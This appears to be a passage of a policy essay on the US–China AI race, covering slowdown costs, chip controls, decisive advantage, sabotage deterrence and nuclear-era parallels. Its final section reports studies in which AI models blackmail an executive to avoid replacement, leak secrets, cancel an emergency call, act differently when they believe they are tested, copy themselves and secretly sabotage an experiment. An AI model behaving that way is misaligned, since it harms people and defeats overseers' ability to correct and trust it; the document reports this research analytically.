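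Some of those ways already exist. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, customers can see the model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden, because many of those actions run on their own computers. A distiller can test the code and train on whatever passes. Alibaba's campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks.

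Preventing distillation would help a democracy that wants to slow down by increasing its lead, which is a different benefit from the one ChinaTalk describes. If Chinese companies could no longer copy American models, the lead might grow from about 7 months towards 13. But their speed would then depend less on what American companies did, so an American slowdown would no longer slow them much. The United States therefore cannot expect the full benefit of both a larger lead and a follower that slows down when it does.

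### A worked example: one year at 70% speed

Suppose the United States leads by seven months, and a law then reduces the speed of its frontier research to 70% for a year. The lead after *t* months is

$$L(t)=L_0-(v_F-v_L)\,t$$

where *L*₀ is the lead at the start, and *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>F</sub> are the speeds of the leader and the follower as shares of their normal speed. The formula measures the lead in months of progress at that normal speed. If China keeps its full speed, the lead after a year is 7 − (1 − 0.7) × 12 = 3.4 months. If half of the American slowdown carries over to China, Chinese speed falls to 85%, and the lead after a year is 5.2 months.

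| | China at full speed | China at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 7 months | 7 months |
| Lead after one year | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Lead after two years | China slightly ahead | 3.4 months |
| Time until the two are level | 23 months | 47 months |

The time to parity is the initial lead divided by the difference in speed, or 7 ÷ 0.3 in one case and 7 ÷ 0.15 in the other. With a nine-month lead, parity would take 30 or 60 months. These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured how much a Chinese laboratory slows down when an American one does, and the 85% is only a midpoint between no effect and a full one.

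In both cases, a year at 70% speed shrinks the lead by between a quarter and a half, which is a real loss but far from the defeat that Trump and Bessent warn about. A longer slowdown could lose the lead. Suppose a dangerous ability is 28 months away at full American speed. At 70% it would be 40 months away, which gives safety researchers the extra year that Amodei wants. But China, starting seven months behind, would get there first, in month 35, if it kept going at full speed. At 85% it would arrive in month 41, about a month after the United States. A unilateral slowdown long enough to satisfy Amodei is therefore compatible with his own rule only if China slows down too, for whatever reason.

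The column that assumes China keeps its full speed is probably too pessimistic, because part of that speed comes from following the leader, which China could no longer do once it caught up. On IFP's figures, Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind without distillation, so they might catch up quickly and then find it hard to pull ahead.

IFP's reasoning also allows a rough check on how much lead would be lost. If 16 times the compute adds 13 months of lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then one doubling adds 3.25 months. A law that halved American research compute would therefore shorten the US lead by 3.25 months. Under Parrack's rule, halving the compute slows work to about 70% speed, which would shorten the lead by 3.6 months in the first year if China doesn't slow down.

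The two methods give similar losses for the first year but diverge after that. By IFP's reasoning, a laboratory with half the chips falls 3.25 months behind where it would have been and stays that far behind, provided its stock of chips keeps growing at the usual rate. Under the speed formula, it falls another 3.6 months behind every year. ChinaTalk's view that the United States would lose less ground than people expect relies on the more favourable assumption, that the loss doesn't keep growing. A short slowdown looks tolerable under either method, but a cap lasting several years would be risky because the loss would depend heavily on which method is right.

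### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety rules that legislators have passed would slow American companies by far less than 30%. Scott Alexander estimated their cost in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law with similar requirements.

Alexander started with the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for catastrophic abilities, which he put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company that did the work itself, which is at most a thousandth of the cost of a training run of $25 billion or more. People who had worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the rules that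 campaigners would probably ask for next, such as independent audits and chips that report their location. With 2% of its training budget spent this way, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one 9.8 times as large.

At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the difference amounts to about three days. Even if Alexander's figure were ten times too low, the rules would shorten the lead by less than a month.

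Alexander's calculation treats delay as an ordinary expense. A company can make up for the cost of a test by buying more chips, but that won't recover a month spent waiting for a licence. A compulsory 30-day review before each release would take close to a month off the public lead, however little the review cost. Alexander's 1–2% therefore doesn't cover Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days. Alexander also favours safety rules, which may bias his estimate, but his sums are simple enough for an opponent to redo with other numbers.

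Alexander thinks rules for organizations that use AI could do more damage. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Such rules could slow the spread of AI through the economy, an area where he considers China the stronger competitor, because they fall on thousands of small users who may decide not to use AI at all. They would not make any frontier model safer.

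### Chip sales, smuggling and theft

Chip policy could affect the American lead more than pacing for a year would. Alexander cites IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at its usual rate would reduce that ratio to 10, and it would fall to about 2 if Washington also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

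| Change | Effect on compute or speed | Approximate cost to the US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety rules | Compute ratio falls from 10 to 9.8 | 3 days |
| One year of research at 70% speed | China at 85% or at full speed | 1.8 to 3.6 months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | Ratio falls from 31 to 10 | 5 months |
| Open sales of advanced chips | Ratio falls from 10 to 2 | 7.5 months |

The losses in the first, third and fourth rows again assume 3.25 months per doubling. IFP's ratios describe the chips added in one year, so the full effect would appear only if the same pattern continued until the new chips outnumbered the old. The figures are rough, and IFP itself argues for protecting the American advantage in compute. But the differences between the rows are large enough to remain even if the figures are considerably wrong. Alexander notes that David Sacks opposed both safety regulation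 and strict controls on chip exports, a combination that is hard to justify as a way to stay ahead of China.

Enforcement was still contentious in late 2026. American officials suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, had diverted some of them to China. Bessent pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy Over Reluctance to Flag Nvidia Chip* (2026), relaying a CNN report. The Commerce Department had so far declined to put the company on its list of restricted buyers. In his November essay, Amodei endorsed three bills on chips, including a Chip Security Act.

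A thief who copied the weights of the best American model could immediately erase the country's lead in models. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, says American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need government help. He argues that slowing down would give them time to improve their security, and Anthropic gave the same reason for its own delay.

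A delay used to improve security can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about staying ahead. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, or a fifth of a seven-month lead. If a successful theft would eliminate the whole lead, a six-week delay breaks even when it reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The break-even point is lower if smaller-scale research recovers part of the six weeks, and higher if the thief lacks the chips to run the stolen model widely or to train its successor, because the theft would then do less harm. A delay that companies use for something other than security doesn't have this benefit.

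### If AI speeds up its own development

The worked example assumes that each laboratory's speed stays constant. Recursive self-improvement would break that assumption, because a laboratory with better models would also improve them faster. If every month of progress made research 10% faster, a laboratory seven months ahead would work almost twice as fast as its follower, and its lead would grow without extra effort. If it had given up half of that lead beforehand, it would be only about 40% faster, so a few months that would hardly matter if speeds stayed constant could decide who stays ahead.

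This is the best argument against giving up any of the lead, but its strength depends on when AI starts to speed up AI research and by how much. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Nobody knows whether each month of progress would add 10% to the speed of research or 1%. Shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results could also stop the acceleration early.

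The same process makes a slowdown more valuable, because when research runs twice as fast, people have half as long to check each model before the next one arrives. Amodei's compulsory wait would keep a new model out of capability research until people had examined it. The wait would therefore slow progress most when AI contributed most to research, which is also when skipping it would be most dangerous.

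The United States would still have an advantage in compute after such a process began. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with more chips can run more of them. If Parrack is right, an American laboratory would work 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models, and it could slow down considerably before losing that advantage. His estimate assumes that the compute ratio stays at 3.5 to 1. If smuggling or open sales cut the ratio to 2, the same rule would make the American laboratory only 1.4 times as fast, and slowing to 70% of that speed would eliminate its advantage.

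## Would an advantage gained by ignoring restraints last?

A country can have the best AI model for months without gaining a permanent advantage over its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at or near the top of most rankings for about a year after its release in March 2023. Other companies then matched it, and no government had become dominant by then. A Chinese lead as large as the present American one would probably be temporary too, unless something made it grow.

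RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two views of what happens after a country takes the lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. On the first view, rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, so the early advantage wears off, and the only question is how quickly. On the second, the leader uses AGI to entrench itself and permanently limits its rivals' ability to compete. With most earlier technologies, the leader's advantage wore off, so anyone who expects a permanent one has to explain why AI would be an exception.

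### How a small lead could become decisive

The best-known explanation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a leader gains one depends largely on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in almost every field. In past contests over strategic technologies, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. With a gap that size, the leader would finish a transition that took days before anyone else started, but several countries would go through it together if it took decades.

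According to Transformer, after ChatGPT came out, policy circles in Washington adopted Bostrom's idea, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. The belief that it would arrive suddenly matters most, because a gradual arrival would give rivals time to respond.

Bostrom describes the speed of the transition with a simple ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

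Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Optimisation power grows slowly while people do the research, but under recursive self-improvement it grows with the AI's own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then doubles at regular intervals. A leader that is *L* months ahead on the same path has 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times the follower's ability, where *T* is the doubling time in months.

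With a seven-month lead, the leader would be 1.5 times as capable as its rival if AI ability doubled every year, 5 times if it doubled every three months, and 128 times if it doubled every month. There is no agreed unit for AI ability, so these numbers only illustrate how much the advantage depends on the doubling time. Some philosophers, including David Thorstad, expect good ideas to become harder to find. The doubling time would then lengthen, and a seven-month lead would matter less.

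An advantage in ability must also become an advantage in power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could answer them. It might even build missile defences that made a rival's nuclear weapons useless. For this to happen:

1. AI must take over nearly all the research on its successors, without improvement soon becoming much harder.
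2. The leader must stop rivals from copying or disrupting the work.
3. It must turn inventions into working equipment before the others catch up.
4. That equipment must neutralise nuclear forces.
5. The AI must keep obeying the leader, and the leader must be willing to use it.

The five conditions aren't independent, because an AI that satisfied the first would also be good at security, engineering and weapons design. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. The true probability could be much higher, and nobody has a sound way to calculate it.

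### AI that keeps a dictator in power

Permanence can also mean that a regime never falls, however powerful it is compared with other states. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik tallied the ways 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column of the table below adds what AI would have to do to prevent each kind of fall.

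| How the leader fell | Leaders | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 (68%) | Detect plots among officers, or replace the officers |
| Popular uprising | 32 (11%) | Find organisers early, or attack crowds when soldiers refuse |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 (10%) | Make repression cheap enough that the ruler need not concede |
| Assassination | 20 (7%) | Protect the ruler better than bodyguards do |
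| Foreign intervention | 16 (5%) | Help defeat a foreign army |

Most of these leaders fell to people inside their own regimes. The automated repression that Anthropic warns of could protect a ruler from such insiders by reducing the number of people whose loyalty he needs. But somebody still has to maintain the software, approve updates and hold the passwords. A coup that once took several army units might take a dozen engineers, so automation could make plots rarer but easier to carry out.

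Rulers also die of old age, and their successors may change course, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could prevent such changes by storing the founders' aims exactly, keeping many copies and continuing to enforce them after the founders' deaths. This requires AI whose own goals stay fixed for as long as the regime lasts. The regime must also be safe from outside attack, so a permanent dictatorship would need something close to world domination, or an agreement with every power able to overthrow it.

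A regime can last a long time without gaining power abroad. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 with much cruder tools than AI, and the country is still poor and weak. A police state also needs cameras and reliable software more than it needs the world's most capable model. If current AI can make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow, a democracy would not prevent that by abandoning its safety rules.

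### What wears a lead away

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that either the United States or China can win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he divides the competition into the best models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over which technologies the rest of the world uses, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker models and build AI into machines.

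Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races. A country that reaches the frontier first still has to bring AI into its armed forces and economy. This is persuasive as long as AI progresses at a pace institutions can follow, but less so if AI takes over research. The same system might then design better robots, chips and factories, so a lead in models would spread to the other areas.

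Copying would erode a Chinese lead much as it has eroded the American one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and American spies could try the same in China. But a Chinese government that wanted to dominate the world would stop its laboratories from releasing open-weight models, which would make copying harder.

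Manufacturing limits how quickly any country can benefit from a lead in AI, because an aircraft that AI designs still has to be built. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015. AI could shorten the design work and perhaps some of the testing, but it would save less time on building a plant, training its workers and obtaining materials.

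This obstacle would hinder China less than it would the United States. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds more than half of the world's new ships by tonnage. If both countries had the same AI, China could probably turn designs into hardware faster. Adoption in ordinary businesses is a separate problem, and Ding's research suggests it takes much longer than invention. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* therefore describes the competition as a marathon to get AI widely adopted.

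Nuclear weapons make it very hard for one state to dominate another that has them. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find nearly all of the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. Suppose eight are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, it finds all eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. A new kind of sensor might find either all of them or none, so the chances may not be independent. Even then, a government would be risking its own cities on a method it had never tried in war.

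The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks defenders could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less confident in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning about the limits of prediction, but it gives no reason to expect the attacker's AI to succeed.

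Other countries would also resist. Japan, South Korea and European countries would have strong reasons to pool their resources with the United States if China appeared close to dominance. Advanced AI chips depend on Taiwanese factories and on Dutch and Japanese equipment, so no country now controls everything it needs for a permanent lead. China controls many of the rare earths that other manufacturers need, and it has restricted exports in retaliation for American chip controls, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes.

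However, alliances sometimes fail. Between 230 and 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another, partly because it had bribed and divided the coalitions against it. But the unified empire fell apart within about 15 years, so even defeating all its main rivals did not secure Qin lasting rule.

A state that ignores restraints may also damage itself. According to a July 2026 RAND paper, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if it is better at withstanding and recovering from AI accidents. Resilience matters more as failures spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains. A reckless leader would lose ground this way only if an accident were serious enough to set it back and its rivals escaped the same damage.

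### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also attack a dangerous AI project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would stand by while another gained total dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work roughly as follows:

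1. Each state watches the other's largest AI projects.
2. One state prepares an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research on its successors without people.
3. The other state objects and carries out limited sabotage, such as a cyberattack, to show that it is serious.
4. If the project continues, the sabotage escalates and may end with physical attacks on data centres.
5. Because both states expect this, neither starts a recursion.

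Hendrycks and Khoja believe states already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If the threat of sabotage worked, neither a dictatorship nor a democracy could gain a lasting advantage by ignoring restraints, because its rivals would wreck the project first.

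Wildeford and Delaney object that AI progress comes in small steps, with no equivalent of a missile launch, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. The attacker would also risk a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

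The threat also depends on good intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis writes that such proposals assume outsiders can recognise some level of progress and interrupt it in time. He fears that a recursion could be over within days or weeks.

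Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fleet of AIs engineering the next generation by themselves is a usable red line, and that most projections have such a recursion taking months to years. They add that vague threats can also work, since American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This example is weak because a rival might be saving such an attack for a war. They give a better answer to a complaint about attribution, which is that sabotage aims to stop a project rather than punish anyone, so it can succeed even if nobody knows who did it.

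Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a harder problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that defies it and suffers sabotage also loses its programme. It might as well try. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *V* the value of winning, and *D* the damage from sabotage beyond the loss of the project. Racing is then worse than stopping only if

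$$pD>(1-p)V$$

If sabotage works half the time, the extra damage must exceed the value of winning to deter a state. If it works nine times in ten, the damage must still exceed a ninth of that value. A cyberattack on a data centre is unlikely to do that much damage when the prize is world domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its preparations would warn everyone else. The inequality assumes that stopping brings no benefit, and their proposal works even better if it does. A state that stops no longer has to fear domination if it can confirm that its rival has stopped too. The proposal's transparency and verification measures are meant to provide that confirmation, and they make the proposal closer to an enforced agreement than to a system of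 threats.

Sabotage may only delay a country's AI programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year and later enriched more uranium than before. A year's delay could decide a fast AI race, but it would not permanently stop a rich country with many data centres.

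Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. According to the Cairo Review, suspicion alone could have the same effect, and China might act against Taiwan if it believed Taiwanese chips were about to give American companies AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives states to race. They recommend defences that would let the United States survive a rival's breakthrough, which would also make the breakthrough less valuable.

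### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The closest historical parallel to the sceptics' fear is the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which a dictatorship cheated on a ban while democracies complied. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, the day it opened for signature, and then greatly expanded the work the treaty prohibited. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height. By his account, a single plant in Kazakhstan could have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

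The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union therefore had a near monopoly among the great powers for almost two decades, but gained very little from it. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and Moscow could not threaten to use these weapons without admitting it had broken the treaty. Soviet nuclear missiles could already destroy any city that anthrax could attack. Nobody has confirmed that the Soviet Union ever used the programme's weapons in war.

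The programme instead killed at least 66 Soviet citizens after anthrax spores escaped in April 1979 from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved that in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

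A defector did more than the treaty to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev the next year. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation and ordered the work to end. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme.

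The sceptics are right that this case shows an authoritarian state may cheat on a huge scale and go undiscovered for years, but it does not support their claim that cheating brings lasting power. However, the United States could tolerate the Soviet violation because its nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack, and it might have no comparable protection against superior AI. A secret AI could also be useful every day, for instance to break into foreign networks or improve weapons, without its owner having to threaten anyone.

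### The broken test moratorium of 1961

The Soviet Union also openly broke an informal moratorium on nuclear testing, which it, the United States and Britain had observed since November 1958. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Nikita Khrushchev had promised not to test unless the Western powers did so first, but in July 1961 he told his weapons scientists to prepare. He announced the decision at the end of August, and testing began on 1 September.

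By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests. The largest bomb, tested on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed about 27 tonnes, too heavy for any missile of the time, and never entered regular service. Other tests were more useful. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the series had included novel designs and brought "substantial gains in weaponry".

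The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. Its atmospheric tests took longer to prepare and began on 25 April 1962, with 31 explosions over the Pacific by November. The Soviet head start in atmospheric testing therefore lasted a little under eight months. It did not change the overall balance, since the United States had roughly nine or ten times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1961. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

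The physicist Andrei Sakharov had warned Khrushchev that new tests would mainly help the Americans, who could use them to improve their own weapons. Sakharov was partly right. The moratorium left Kennedy determined "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He concluded that a state should check its rival's compliance and keep its own laboratories ready, but he still thought a treaty was worth having.

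A democracy that slowed AI could follow the same advice if it kept its chips, staff and unfinished models ready for use. It might get less warning than Kennedy did, because a training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre, while a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves fallout that foreign aircraft can collect. An eight-month delay could also put it much further behind with AI. If capability doubled every month, a rival that started eight months earlier would be 256 times as capable, whereas the Soviet bombs of September 1961 helped scientists design the bombs of October only by providing data.

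### Four years with the only bomb

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The bombing of Hiroshima gave away the most valuable secret, that such a bomb worked, and Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, passed the design of its plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, nearly four years after it happened.

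The United States got little obedience from the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, more flexible at a conference in London in September 1945. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded almost nothing. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June.

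One reason was that the threat was smaller than it looked. The United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 at the end of 1948. Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. Stalin also tried to appear unafraid, telling a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He had good reason to doubt that Truman would kill hundreds of thousands of people over a dispute about Berlin.

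Later nuclear powers had the same difficulty. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared more than 200 coercive threats since 1918 and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than others at forcing concessions. The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, takes AI seriously but is sceptical that it would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The United States' failure to keep the bomb to itself supports his view. The arms race that followed also made the United States less safe. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), Kennedy put the chance of disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

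The United States was a democracy and chose not to exploit its nuclear monopoly fully. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it got the bomb, but Truman did not do so. His restraint is poor evidence of what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly. Advanced AI would also give its owner options that are easier to threaten and carry out than mass killing, such as disabling a rival's laboratories or reading its leaders' messages.

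Having the bomb also didn't make a country better at building bombs. The American stockpile reached about 170 in 1949 because workers had produced more plutonium and engineers had simplified assembly, and Soviet workers could do the same at their own speed. An AI that did its owner's research would make each month of monopoly more productive than the last. If its ability doubled every year, a four-year monopoly would end with the leader 16 times as capable as its rival. If it doubled every month, the leader would reach that advantage in four months, and a rival would have to steal or sabotage the system before then.

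## Would misaligned AI threaten an authoritarian regime as well?

A government that wants lasting power from AI needs systems that keep obeying it, and owning the systems does not guarantee their obedience. Chinese and American developers train models by much the same methods, and these can produce a system that does well in training but later acts against its owner's wishes. Researchers have found such behaviour in models from both countries, though mostly in artificial tests, and no known case has endangered a government. How much misaligned AI would harm a dictatorship depends partly on how the regime handles bad news and whom it trusts.

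### Why owning a system does not make it obey

Developers train a model by giving it tasks, scoring what it does and adjusting its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, rather than by programming its aims directly. The philosopher Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, gives the example of a chatbot that scores well when its users feel happier. It may learn to flatter them and repeat opinions they already hold, even if nobody intended it to.

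In simplified form, training searches for

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[r\left(s,\pi(s)\right)\right]$$

Here π is a way of behaving, *s* is a situation from the training set *D*, and *r* is the score for what the model does in that situation. The developer chooses the situations and the scoring, but the formula has no term for the developer's intentions or for who owns the chips. A dictator's engineers can reward loyalty to the ruler, but training will then favour whatever behaviour scores as loyal, so a loyal model and one that acts loyal only during training would get the same score.

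Testing catches some of these failures. But if a model passes 1,000 independent tests without one failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a ministry that gave the model a million tasks a day might get about 3,000 failures.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. In one experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail an executive and told it to first consider whether it was in a test. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed him 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

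An agent's failures can also affect more computers than a chatbot's, because an agent can run programs, use passwords and contact any computer on the internet. If it could copy itself to another machine, it might survive a shutdown. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-replicating Red Line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents to make working copies of themselves. An agent built on Meta's Llama succeeded in 50% of trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen in 90%.

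The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the risk of self-replication into the environment, the model's capability, and a threat source, which is whatever makes the system depart from what people intended. The Fudan experiment showed that a model could copy itself in a favourable environment, but people had instructed it to, so the experiment did not show a misaligned aim.

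Larger models are harder to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so at one byte each a copy would take up a terabyte. Sending it over a one-gigabit connection would take more than two hours, and running it would require a server with several expensive chips. But an agent can do harm abroad while still running on its developer's computers, by reaching other systems over the internet.

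### Chinese and American models in the same test

Anthropic's study covered 16 models, including two from China, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each played an assistant that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant that day. In the espionage scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company asked for confidential blueprints.

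The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, which was usually to serve American interests. They also closed off milder options. For example, emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. The table shows how often six of the models misbehaved in 100 runs of each version.

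| Model | Country | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 9% | About 0% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | US | 15% | About 0% | 6% |

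The developer's country explains little of this. With both pressures present, DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed about as often as GPT-4.1, while Qwen3 and GPT-4o rarely did. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs, the highest rate among ten models. Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived.

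When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked a document, in one run out of 100. The goal mattered less than the conflict. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under all eight goals tested, from 2% of runs when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy. Nobody tested a goal such as serving a ruling party, but the results give a regime little reason to think it could protect itself by choosing the right goal.

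Explicitly prohibiting blackmail and leaks helped only partly. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

These rates do not predict how often models misbehave in practice. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke two of Anthropic's own models, and the company knew of no such case in real use. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a later rerun by other researchers, with 22 models and about 7,000 responses. In an earlier round, more permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, from 18% to 68%. The operator's instructions can therefore raise the rate of such behaviour as well as lower it.

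*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that newer models have improved on the original blackmail test but show failures in new tests. In one simulation, an AI laboratory told an agent to run an experiment the agent had earlier objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took one hidden action in 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 took none, but it openly interfered without permission in eight runs.

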